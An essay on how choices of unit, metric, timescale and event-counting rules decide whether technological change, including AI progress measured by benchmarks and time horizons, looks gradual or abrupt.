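# Gradual or Abrupt: How the Unit of Change, Timing and Dependence Decide What a Technological Transformation Looks Like

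## What must be settled before a change can be called gradual or abrupt?

A technological transformation occurs when new technology changes how people do some large part of their work, such as farming, printing, transport or making medicines. Historians and economists have long argued over whether such transformations are gradual or abrupt. The Industrial Revolution is the usual example, and there is now a similar dispute about AI "takeoff", the passage from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Much of the disagreement arises because people are timing different things. One writer may be timing the world economy and another a single trade, and a change that took a century across the economy may have taken five years in the trade.

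A change is gradual if a given unit takes a long time to undergo it, relative to a stated timescale, and abrupt if the unit takes a short time. Anyone who calls a change gradual or abrupt therefore makes four choices, knowingly or not: the unit, the quantity measured, the timescale used for comparison, and the points at which the change starts and ends.

### The four choices

The **unit** is the thing whose transformation someone is timing, such as a task, a firm, a city, a sector, a country or the world economy. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (1994) that technology contributes fairly steadily to overall growth even though its history in individual sectors is very unsteady. Methods in a sector may stay much the same for decades or even centuries until a breakthrough overturns them. If the breakthroughs fall at different dates in different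 sectors, the total can still rise smoothly, so technological change in the same century can be accurately described as steady or abrupt, depending on the unit.

A change can also be gradual at one level of an industry and abrupt at another. In *Technological Change within Nested Hierarchies*, Jeffrey Funk traced information technology from 1945 to 1995. Vacuum tubes improved gradually, largely because radio and television makers wanted better ones. By the early 1950s, they were good enough for manufacturers to build mainframe computers, which Funk classes as a discontinuity in office equipment. The firms that bought mainframes then automated their accounting, billing and payroll over several years, which he describes as an evolution. Silicon transistors were a discontinuity for the semiconductor industry but not for computers, whose makers did not have to rethink their designs very much.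 Funk's cases are good evidence that the level matters, but because he defines a discontinuity as a large rethinking of designs and customers, they are poor evidence of how fast anything changed.

The **quantity** measured matters just as much. *Radical Change as Gradual Transformation*, by the sociologist Ulrich Dolata (2011), describes how the pharmaceutical industry adopted genetic engineering. The first genetically engineered drug, human insulin, reached the market in 1982. In 2006, 24 years later, drugs with genetically engineered ingredients still made up only about 10 percent of the industry's $643 billion in global sales. Laboratory practice had changed far more completely, since drug research without the new methods had been unthinkable since the 1980s. A count of dominant firms would have shown very little change, because only two of the twenty largest drug companies were biotechnology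 companies. The scale of a graph matters too, as the same figures can look steady or sudden depending on how they are plotted.

The **yardstick of time** must be settled because calendar years alone don't show whether a change was gradual or abrupt. Biologists met this problem in the debate over punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* separates the mode of evolution from its tempo, so a change in body form can look fast on a geological scale and still be gradual. Ten thousand years is a very short time in the fossil record, but it is long enough for hundreds of generations that each differ only slightly from the last.

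Arguments about technology often use two other yardsticks. One compares the change with the earlier trend by counting how many years of progress at the old rate it was worth. The other compares it with the time people need to react. German politicians and campaigners began debating genetic engineering in the late 1970s but, as Dolata recounts, the country had no law on it until 1990. A technical change that took eight years would have been too quick for that legislature, but slow for a laboratory that replaces its equipment every three years.

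The **start and end** are the easiest of the four to fudge. Philosophers distinguish an accomplishment, such as climbing a mountain, from an achievement, such as reaching the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) treats the achievement as always instantaneous, whereas the climb takes time. The German law of 1990 was an achievement in this sense, but making it took over a decade. Dolata dates the internet's transformation of the music industry from the end of the 1990s and allows it up to fifteen years. Counting from the compact disc, which had already made recorded music digital in the 1980s, would give about thirty. Nearly any change looks gradual when measured from the first invention, but many of the same changes look abrupt when measured from the first mass sale. Fixed thresholds, such as 10 and 90 percent of users, at least stop an author from moving the start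 and end to suit the argument.

### Speed, suddenness, discontinuity, unevenness

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and they come apart quite easily.

Speed is the amount of change per unit of time. A change is sudden, or abrupt, when the whole transition from the old state to the new takes little time. A steel industry that adds a million tonnes of capacity every year for forty years is changing fast but not suddenly. When a village's only mill switches from water to electricity in a week, the change is sudden, although it is tiny on a national scale.

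A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose engine efficiency rises by one percentage point a year for twenty years, and then by six points in the next year. The engines are now five years ahead of the trend, so the jump is worth five years. A wholly new kind of machine can spread abruptly, but no discontinuity can be calculated for it because there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The measure can also pick out changes that nobody living through them would find sudden. If a thousand years' worth of progress at a medieval rate took place in fifty years, it would be a huge departure from trend, but it would still be spread over most of a working life.

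Unevenness means that units change at different dates or by different amounts. On Dolata's figures, physical recordings still made up 59 percent of annual music sales in the United States in 2009 and 91 percent in Germany. These figures show a difference between the two countries, but not how long the change took in either. The between-unit spread is how far apart in time different units change, and the within-unit duration is how long the change takes inside one of them.

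### What philosophers say an event is

When a transformation arrives in several bursts, each burst may be abrupt if it is a separate event, but if the bursts are parts of one event, that event may have lasted a century. Whether the transformation is called gradual or abrupt therefore also depends on an individuation rule, a rule for deciding when several changes count as one event.

Philosophers have studied the related question of when two descriptions refer to the same event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* surveys the main answers. A hypothetical case will show how they differ. Over thirty years, a thousand bakeries in one country stop kneading by hand and buy machines.

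Donald Davidson at first held that two descriptions refer to the same event if what they describe has exactly the same causes and effects. On this view, the bakeries' purchases of kneading machines are a thousand separate events. They share a cause in the machine's invention, but each purchase also had its own causes, such as a baker's loan or bad back, and its own effects on one shop's bread.

Jaegwon Kim took an event to be an object having a property at a time, which he wrote as [x, P, t]. Two events are the same exactly when they have the same object, property and time. If each bakery is an object, there are again a thousand events. But Kim's account also allows the object to be the national baking trade and the time to be thirty years, in which case there is only one event.

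Critics complain that Kim's account produces too many events. Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar count as two, because being a stabbing and being a killing are different properties. This is odd in a theory of what events are, but it may be closer to an advantage for someone timing a transformation. Filling in Kim's formula requires naming the unit, what changed about it, and the dates, though it doesn't require a yardstick for the change. Myles Brand's objection is more awkward for this purpose. He pointed out that some events, such as a change in the weather, have no obvious object. A general rise in prices seems similar. Brand suggested using a region of space and time in place of the object.

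W. V. O. Quine held, and Davidson later agreed, that an event is whatever fills a region of space and time, and that two events are the same if they fill the same region. Quine allowed the region to be scattered in any way, so the thousand bakeries over thirty years are one event, each bakery is another, and the bakeries of the northern counties are one more. The drawback is that two changes in exactly the same place and period become a single event. If a bakery brought in machines and night shifts over the same months, Kim would count two events and Quine one.

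None of this is enough to determine how many events occurred. A historian can use an identity condition to establish that two descriptions refer to the same event, but events also have parts, as a war has battles, so "one war" and "forty battles" can both be correct. Someone still has to choose which level to count at, and in most arguments about technology nobody has. Lawyers have to choose when money depends on the answer.

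### One occurrence or two: the World Trade Center

In July 2001 the developer Larry Silverstein's company, which had just won a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center in New York, insured the property for about $3.5 billion "per occurrence" with about two dozen insurers. On 11 September hijackers flew two airliners into the twin towers sixteen minutes apart, destroying both towers. Everyone agreed that the loss was far above $3.5 billion. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attack was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two.

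Only one of the insurers had issued a final policy. The others had signed binders, which are short temporary contracts, and the courts had to decide what wording applied to each. The September 2003 appeal ruling, OpenJurist's *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, dealt with four insurers. Three had signed on the basis of WilProp, a form from Silverstein's broker. It treated all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, however long they took and however wide an area they covered. The judges held that two crashes under a single coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes, so there was one occurrence under that wording and no need for a jury to consider the question.

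The fourth insurer, Travelers, had insisted on its own form, which left the word "occurrence" undefined. Silverstein's lawyers argued that New York law therefore defined an occurrence as the direct physical cause of a loss, so the two planes were two occurrences. They relied on a 1959 case in which the court counted two accidents after two walls in adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart during one heavy rainstorm.

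The 2003 judges were not persuaded. The older case concerned liability insurance, which pays for harm that the policyholder negligently does to others. The builders in that case were responsible for their walls but not for the weather, so it made sense to look at each badly built wall and ignore the rain. Property insurance covers the owner's buildings whether or not anyone was negligent. The judges found that New York law had no single meaning of "occurrence", and they left the Travelers question to a jury.

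The first jury then found that all but three of the insurers on trial had followed the WilProp form, under which the attacks were one occurrence (Cozen O'Connor, *Insurance Coverage Observer*, 2007). In December 2004, a second jury found that the attacks were two occurrences for nine other insurers, which entitled Silverstein to as much as $2.2 billion from them, double their cover (Bagli, *New York Times*, 2004). The appeals court upheld both results in October 2006 (Claims Journal, *Court Upholds Juries' Rulings in World Trade Center Claims*, 2006). It explained that the number of occurrences depended on what Silverstein and each insurer had meant by "occurrence" (vLex, *Sr Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center*, 2006).

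Business Insurance (2007) reported that insurers who owed a single limit provided $2.41 billion of cover, and those who owed up to two limits provided $1.13 billion. Adding the first figure to twice the second gives $4.67 billion, within rounding of the $4.68 billion that Business Insurance gave as the most Silverstein could collect. JURIST's *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached* (2007) reported that he settled all outstanding claims with seven insurers for $2 billion in May 2007. That brought his total to about $4.6 billion.

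The attack therefore counted as one event for insurers with about two thirds of the cover and as two events for the rest, and appeal courts upheld both answers. Nobody disagreed about what the planes had done, so the count depended on how an event was defined. A sensible definition depends on what the count is for, as the comparison with the two walls shows. Someone studying a technological transformation has no contract to consult, but can still choose a definition that suits the purpose and state it.

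### Three rules for counting

Three working rules cover most cases that come up in arguments about technology. Their order is practical and does not come from any of the sources above.

- **Count by group.** Every unit that changes is one event. The thousand bakeries are a thousand events. This suits questions about what the people in each group lived through.
- **Count by common cause.** Changes that go back to the same cause are one event, whatever their dates. This is close to the WilProp wording, and it suits questions about responsibility or about what could have prevented the change. Its weak point is that causes run back indefinitely, so someone has to say how remote a cause may be.
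- **Count by time gap.** Changes belong to one event if no more than a stated interval separates each from the next. This suits questions about whether people had time to recover or adapt in between.

The gap rule is easy to test because, unlike the other two, it requires only dates. Suppose six sectors change in years 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30. The intervals between successive changes are 1, 1, 7, 1 and 19 years.

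| Longest gap that still joins two changes | Number of events | Years each event covers | Length of the longest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 | 1–3, 10–11, 30 | 2 years |
| 8 years | 2 | 1–11, 30 | 10 years |
| 20 years | 1 | 1–30 | 29 years |

The dates are the same in every row, but a two-year gap divides the history into three short bursts, while a twenty-year gap makes it one transformation lasting a generation. The exact gap matters less than the table might suggest, since any gap from 7 years to just under 19 gives two events. An author can report that range, and a wide range is some reason to think the grouping reflects the history rather than the choice of rule.

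The rule chains changes together, so with an eight-year gap the changes in years 1 and 11 end up in one event although they are ten years apart. A sector that changed every two years for a century would form a single hundred-year event. A single event is therefore not necessarily abrupt, and the larger the allowed gap, the more gradual each event tends to look.

The other two rules treat the same six dates differently. Counting by group gives six events. Counting by cause might give two overlapping events, if one invention caused the changes in years 1, 2, 3 and 30 and another caused those in years 10 and 11.

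### Levinthal and Dolata on where the break lies

The management scholar Daniel Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, used some of these distinctions to reconcile the gradual and abrupt pictures of technology. He borrowed the idea of speciation, the splitting-off of a new species, from punctuated equilibrium. In his account, the critical event usually occurs when people apply an existing technology to a new field of use, not when the technology itself is transformed. Users in the new field want different things from the technology and may have much more money to spend, so a new form of it can develop. That form may then spread to other fields and replace what people used there.

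Levinthal traces wireless communication from Heinrich Hertz's experiments to modern wireless telephony. Hertz built his apparatus in the 1880s to show that electromagnetic waves existed, so it only had to work across a laboratory. Ships needed equipment that worked over long distances, and broadcasters later needed to send voices and music to ordinary households. An engineer following the equipment could see one improvement after another, while a shipping line or a newspaper saw something new arrive. On this account, the technology changes gradually but enters each field abruptly, and both descriptions can be true because they refer to different units of change.

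Dolata argues that change in a sector that looks radical after ten, twenty or thirty years is the sum of many smaller changes in technology, company organisation, law and habits of use, rather than a short break between two stable periods. Drug companies, for example, took up genetic engineering hesitantly during the 1980s and used it alongside chemical synthesis. Record companies spent years defending the CD before they tried subscriptions and advertising.

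Levinthal and Dolata again differ partly because they use different units. Levinthal times the entry of a technology into a field, while Dolata times the reorganisation of a whole sector, including its laws, which is unlikely to be quick. But they also disagree about what should count as the critical event. Dolata's two cases show convincingly that the change came in many steps, but less clearly that it was slow, at least for music. He calls that transformation extraordinarily dynamic, and fifteen years is not long for an industry that had relied on physical recordings for about a century. In biologists' terms, he has established the mode of the change but not its tempo. A record-shop owner who had signed a twenty-year lease in 1998 could accept every step in Dolata's account and still call the change abrupt.

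## Can the choice of measure turn a steady change into a sudden one?

People who agree on the unit can still disagree about whether it changed suddenly, because they can measure the change in several ways. They may compare it with the earlier trend, ask when the new technology became good enough to replace the old one, or look at how steeply a graph rises. Each method requires choices that can make steady progress look like a jump or hide a jump.

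### Counting a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for technologies that had leapt ahead of their past progress, hoping to learn how likely AI is to do the same. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a leap by working out how many years the gain over the last record would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracting the years it actually took. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

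The group called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least a hundred years of expected progress, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one day, most people would call the change abrupt. But the group's method counts no discontinuity, because the technology has only caught up with its trend.

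Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 trends (38 in her summary). Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic superconductor. Another 53 events caused smaller or less clear jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. Grace treats that share as an upper bound because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them.

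### The first Atlantic cable

Until the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks the fastest way to send a 140-character message across the Atlantic. The fastest ships averaged about 11 knots in 1841 and a little over 14 knots by 1856, a gain of 0.21 knots a year. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took about 16 hours to send by cable, so 140 characters, or roughly 25 words, would have taken about four hours. Dividing the length of the crossing by that time gives a speed of about 455 knots. The gain of 441 knots equals nearly 2,090 years of progress at the ships' rate, and AI Impacts reports a discontinuity of 2,085 years.

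This assumes that ships would have kept gaining the same number of knots every year. If they had instead kept gaining about 1.7 percent a year, they would have reached 455 knots in about 200 years, a speed no steamship could have reached. The jump is large on either assumption, but its size changes tenfold depending on which of these two ordinary curves is used.

The length of the message matters even more. Grace calculates that a ship would have beaten the cable for any message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable put a merchant's one-line order two thousand years ahead of the trend but did nothing to speed up a newspaper correspondent's very long dispatch. The size of the jump also depended on the operators. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), President Buchanan's 149-word reply took only ten hours to send. At that rate, the discontinuity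 would be about two and a half times as large.

The cable also broke after only 400 messages, when an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and ruined the insulation. Eight years passed before another cable worked. AI Impacts compares each new system with the best one so far, so in its figures the Atlantic had a 455-knot message service from 1858 onwards, even though messages went by ship again during those eight years.

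The 1866 cable carried a short message at the equivalent of about 35,000 knots, nearly 80 times as fast as the first cable, yet AI Impacts gives it a smaller discontinuity than the first, at 1,335 years. The first cable had steepened the trend, so each year of past progress now equalled far more knots. Measured against the old steamship trend, the 1866 cable's discontinuity would be about 165,000 years.

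Neither cable appears as a sudden change when the measure is capacity rather than the speed of one short message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015 in bandwidth multiplied by distance, a measure of how much information a system can carry and how far. AI Impacts warns on the page of uncorrected errors but doubts that they affect the conclusion.

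Other cases are just as sensitive. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing along a straight line or an exponential curve. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which Grace used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as a fixed date approaches. On that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years early. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate investigation of historical records, estimates a single jump in 1931 at either 11 or 40.5 years. One of its models puts the first cosmonaut only a year away from the trend, but that model would soon have predicted negative journey times.

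The choice of metric also affects how many jumps appear. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but the evidence does not clearly show that they improved explosives' cost-effectiveness at all. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 per trend for the others. This seems natural, because a builder can push one feature far beyond the record by giving up everything else. The huge ship Great Eastern, for example, apparently never filled its holds. A discontinuity of several hundred years in one feature is therefore weak evidence that the technology as a whole advanced suddenly.

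### Thresholds: horses and chess

The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, shows how a jump can come from steady progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner of 1909. But no plane could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, so this progress didn't affect the transatlantic speed record. By the time planes had the range, they could cross about four times as fast as a liner, so a single flight added sixteen years of improvement to the record.

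Andy Jones's *Horses*, a five-minute talk that the Anthropic researcher published in December 2025, generalizes from such cases, arguing that a technology can improve steadily and still match what it replaces suddenly. In his account, engines improved by about 20 percent every decade for two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Then 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. As Jones puts it, "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." He makes the same claim about chess computers and grandmasters, and about AI and part of his own job.

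At 20 percent a decade, engines would have improved by only 44 percent between 1930 and 1950, so if Jones's numbers are right, a sudden improvement in engines doesn't explain the collapse in horse numbers. But they are round numbers from a very short talk, and the dates don't fit together. He says engines had little effect on horses for 120 years from 1700, but that period ends in 1820, more than a century before the decline he describes. The 90 percent decline needs checking against farm censuses. The number of living horses is also a poor guide to when engines matched them, since a farmer who has bought a tractor may keep his horses for years.

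Chess is a better test because the Elo rating system has a formula for predicting scores from the gap between two players' ratings. A player who leads by d points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of about 382 points, and 10 percent corresponds to a deficit of the same size, so moving between the two takes a change of about 763 points.

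Jones says that computers gained 50 points a year, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 but the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent ten years later. At 50 points a year, that reversal would take just over 15 years, and after ten years the grandmaster would still score about 34 percent. For the reversal to take ten years, computers would have needed to gain about 76 points a year.

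The steady half of his claim is sound. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Whether the reversal was sudden depends on where someone chooses to start and stop the clock:

| Human's expected score falls from | Elo points needed | Years at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 percent | 141 | 2.8 |
| 75 to 25 percent | 382 | 7.6 |
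| 90 to 10 percent | 763 | 15.3 |
| 99 to 1 percent | 1,597 | 31.9 |

Every row describes the same steady improvement, but a journalist could use the top row to report a sudden defeat or the bottom row to report a long struggle. On Jones's own thresholds, the change took more than a third of the forty years of chess he describes, which is quick for a game that people had played for centuries, but not sudden.

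The same arithmetic works for other replacements. The length of the changeover is the gap between the point where the new technology nearly always loses and the point where it nearly always wins, divided by the speed of progress. For chess, the gap is 763 points and progress is 50 points a year, which gives about 15 years. Steady progress produces a sudden changeover only if the gap is narrow or progress is fast.

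Jones's fastest example comes from his own job. In 2024 he and a few colleagues were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new staff at Anthropic. In December the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions. This is one task at one firm, whose staff were very keen to try the product. The six months also include the time his colleagues took to change whom they asked, so they are an imprecise measure of how quickly Claude became as good as him at answering them.

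### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tried to find out how wide the zone is for AI at work. In what they call a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually across a wide range of tasks at once.

The researchers took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and turned them into about 12,000 realistic examples. They gave each example to five of 41 AI models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager could accept the answer without edits and 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. Sixty percent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 percent scored 9.

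The main result is that the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, fall by 0.27 when a task takes a person ten times as long. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks should therefore succeed on about 53 percent of ten-hour tasks. The researchers found a steeper fall of 1.08 using data from an earlier study of research and software tasks by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. That would take the same model from 60 percent to about 34 percent.

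These slopes can be used to estimate how many years models take to go from succeeding at a task one time in ten to succeeding nine times in ten. The log-odds of success must rise by about 4.4. On the METR slope, that requires the length of task a model can handle to double about thirteen and a half times. This takes about four and a half years at one doubling every four months, the fast end of the range METR first reported. On the worker survey's slope and doubling time, it takes about twelve years. Even the crashing wave would therefore last several years, if the slope is right. But a slope estimated across many models at once can be too flat, in which case a real wave might pass more quickly.

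The same study shows how doubling times can suggest a sharp acceleration even when success rates are not rising faster. In their preliminary version of March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the length of task models could handle doubled every 3.8 months. By July, with more data, the estimate was 2.7 months, although the estimated yearly rise in success rates had slipped from 8–11 percentage points to 7.9–10. The doubling time fell because the curve relating success to task length had become flatter, with its slope changing from −0.31 to −0.27. On a flatter curve, a small improvement in success covers a much greater range of task lengths. If the curve were completely flat, the slightest improvement would make the doubling time almost zero. The researchers sensibly prefer to measure progress by success rates.

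METR's shortest tasks explain little of the gap between the two slopes, since leaving them out barely changes METR's slope, which becomes −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take would flatten the survey's curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to account for the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues think that the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, such as the location of a particular bug, whereas much office work has many acceptable ones. Random disagreement between raters would also flatten the survey's curve, because some bad answers would pass and some good ones would fail. Mertens and colleagues play down this effect, perhaps too readily.

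The result has other limits. The researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-4 judged that AI could save at least a tenth of the time, put all the necessary information in the prompt, and told models to answer in no more than 700 words. The test therefore covers little of the work of someone who mainly finds out what customers want. The newest models date from the third quarter of 2025. The survey also measures what AI can do, not how quickly firms adopt it. If the trend continues, models would succeed on 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030, which the researchers regard as a fast scenario.

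The survey is good evidence that self-contained written tasks do not become automatable one narrow band at a time. It is weaker evidence about long projects, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows and a steep curve seems most likely.

### One set of models, two graphs

Elo ratings also show how a change of scale can alter the shape of progress. A gain of 50 points a year makes a straight line on a graph of ratings. But each 50-point gain raises the odds of winning by about a third, so a graph of the odds for the same games would curve upwards exponentially. Over the 15 years of the grandmaster's decline, the computer's odds of winning rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1.

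Two well-known graphs of AI progress differ in much the same way. The research institute Epoch AI combines about fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen in fairly straight lines. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it. The time horizon has risen exponentially.

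Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = S(a × (C − D))

Here S is the logistic curve, which turns log-odds back into a percentage, and a is the benchmark's steepness. METR's formula has the same form, with h for the model's time horizon and t for the time a human needs:

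chance of success = S(a × (log h − log t))

METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon where Epoch's uses capability. If the two organisations are measuring roughly the same underlying progress, a straight line on Epoch's graph should be an exponential curve on METR's.

A rough check supports this. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave them horizons of 3.5 minutes and 214 minutes. The index rose by 24 points while the horizon grew 61-fold, or nearly six doublings, so one doubling corresponds to about four index points. Epoch puts recent progress at 14 or 15 points a year, which implies a doubling about every three and a half months. METR's estimate was 89 days, and later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. Two models are too few to establish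 an exact conversion, but the graphs clearly show the same history.

### Is there a true scale for AI capability?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither graph shows the real shape of progress, even if the two agree. To say that progress is speeding up, one needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Such a scale is hard to find for skill at maths, for example. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right on a test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be silly to say that they are 50 percent better.

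Taking time horizons literally causes a similar problem. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was about one and a third doublings, which sounds more plausible. The essay suggests that the time humans need may rise exponentially with difficulty, since a task slightly beyond someone's ability can take them far longer.

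Epoch's index avoids that absurdity, but it relies on a logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention, to determine how much capability a given rise in score represents. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The choice of curve matters less for the broad picture, since the essay found a correlation of 0.97 between the index and a simple ranking of the models.

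A more serious objection is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. In 2024, when both measures began rising faster, AI companies were introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and researchers were writing many new tests of reasoning. Those tests separate models more sharply than older tests do, so moving to them could make steady progress look faster on the index. METR's longer tasks may have had a similar effect on the time horizon. If so, the two measures share a distortion and do not independently confirm an acceleration. The essay offers this as a possibility that fits the data, and it is hard to establish more than that.

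*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, another essay on the same forum, is less critical of time horizons. It counts them among the more natural measures, since an hour of work means something outside the test. It mainly criticizes tests that mix different kinds of tasks. When the essay appeared, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had 300 problems, so a 20-point jump meant 60 more solved. That could reflect a real leap in mathematical ability or a single trick that solved 60 similar problems, and the score alone doesn't show which.

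The two essays disagree less than they appear to. An eight-hour horizon does describe performance on METR's tasks, and it matters to someone deciding which jobs to hand over to a model. How much "more capable" the model has become is a separate question that may have no numerical answer. The first essay ends up treating money, such as what people will pay for a better model, as the least bad summary. This is one reason to consider world output as a measure of takeoff.

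### A sudden test result inside a steady index

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September. A rise this large in six months looks very sudden.

Epoch's index rose at close to its usual rate, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. At that pace, it rises about eight points in six months, a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

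These results are compatible. When a benchmark's tasks are all about equally difficult, a modest improvement in a model can raise its score most of the way to the maximum. Similarly, a grandmaster's results against a computer can collapse while the computer's rating rises slowly. Developers may also have worked hard on this kind of puzzle, which would have had less effect on the index because it includes dozens of other tests. The scores do not show how much each explanation contributes.

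The shape of the jump also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the best score rose by about 7 a month from March to July and by about 24 a month from July to September, so progress seems to have tripled in speed. But if the score is treated as a chance of success, progress was steady, because the odds of success roughly tripled every month in both periods.

### What survives a change of scale

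Changing an axis from minutes to their logarithm, or to any other scale that keeps the readings in order, cannot change which of two readings is higher or when a model first passed a given mark. METR measured a horizon of just under five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 was the first model on its tests to pass an eight-hour working day, in February 2026, whichever of these scales is used.

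The time between two marks also stays the same when the scale changes. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on its release in March 2023, so the move from there to a full working day took just under three years on every such scale. Claims that progress accelerated, or that a model was ten years ahead of the trend, can change with the scale because they depend on how the axis is spaced or which curve someone extends. The dates when two marks were reached are therefore better evidence of an abrupt change than a steep line.

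But replacing one measure with another is a bigger change than rescaling an axis, and it can even change the date when a model passes a threshold. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The 62.7 percent came from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. The same model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so whether it passed 90 percent that day depends on the harness.

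The ranking of models can also depend on the choice of measure. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes two models tested on FrontierMath. One solved about 60 percent of the ordinary problems and 5 percent of the hardest, while the other solved about 40 percent and 20 percent. Without deciding how much the hardest problems should count, we can't say which model is better at mathematics or how suddenly it became better.

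## If a change reaches some groups long before others, was it gradual?

The change was not necessarily gradual. When a change reaches groups at different dates, the total rises slowly even if every group changes overnight. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether each group had decades to adjust or almost no time.

### Two countries with the same graph

Imagine two countries, each with ten cities of equal size, where people buy water from carriers until engineers connect their homes to the mains. In the first country, the engineers connect one whole city in a single night every four years, from year 2 to year 38. In the second, they connect a fortieth of the homes in every city each year for 40 years.

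The two national graphs are never more than five percentage points apart, although the first country's is a staircase with ten steps and the second's is a straight line. A census taken every four years from the start would show the same share of homes connected in both countries, with 10 percent in year 4, 20 percent in year 8, and so on. The standard deviation of the connection dates, which measures how far a typical home's date lies from the average, is about 11.5 years in both countries.

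A water carrier in the first country loses every customer in one night, while a carrier in the second loses a few a year and may well retire before the last one goes. City figures would also reveal the difference, because in year 20 the first country has five fully connected cities and five with no mains water, while the second has ten half-connected cities.

Some algebra explains why the national figures hide this. Let T be the year in which a home's city starts to convert, and W the number of years the home then waits. The home's connection date is T + W, so its distance from the national average has two parts: how early or late its city started, and how short or long its own wait was. Squaring the sum of those parts and averaging over all homes gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

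var(T + W) = var(T) + var(W) + 2 cov(T, W)

The last term, the covariance, is zero if W is independent of T, meaning that homes wait just as long in cities that start late as in cities that start early. That leaves:

variance of all connection dates = var(T) + var(W)

Here var(T) measures the spread between units, and var(W) depends on how long the change takes within each unit. If a city connects its homes evenly over D years, var(W) is D²/12.

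| How the ten cities convert | var(T) | var(W) | Standard deviation of all dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every four years, each overnight | 132 | 0 | 11.5 years |
| All together, each over 40 years | 0 | 133.3 | 11.5 years |
| One every four years, each over 5 years | 132 | 2.1 | 11.6 years |
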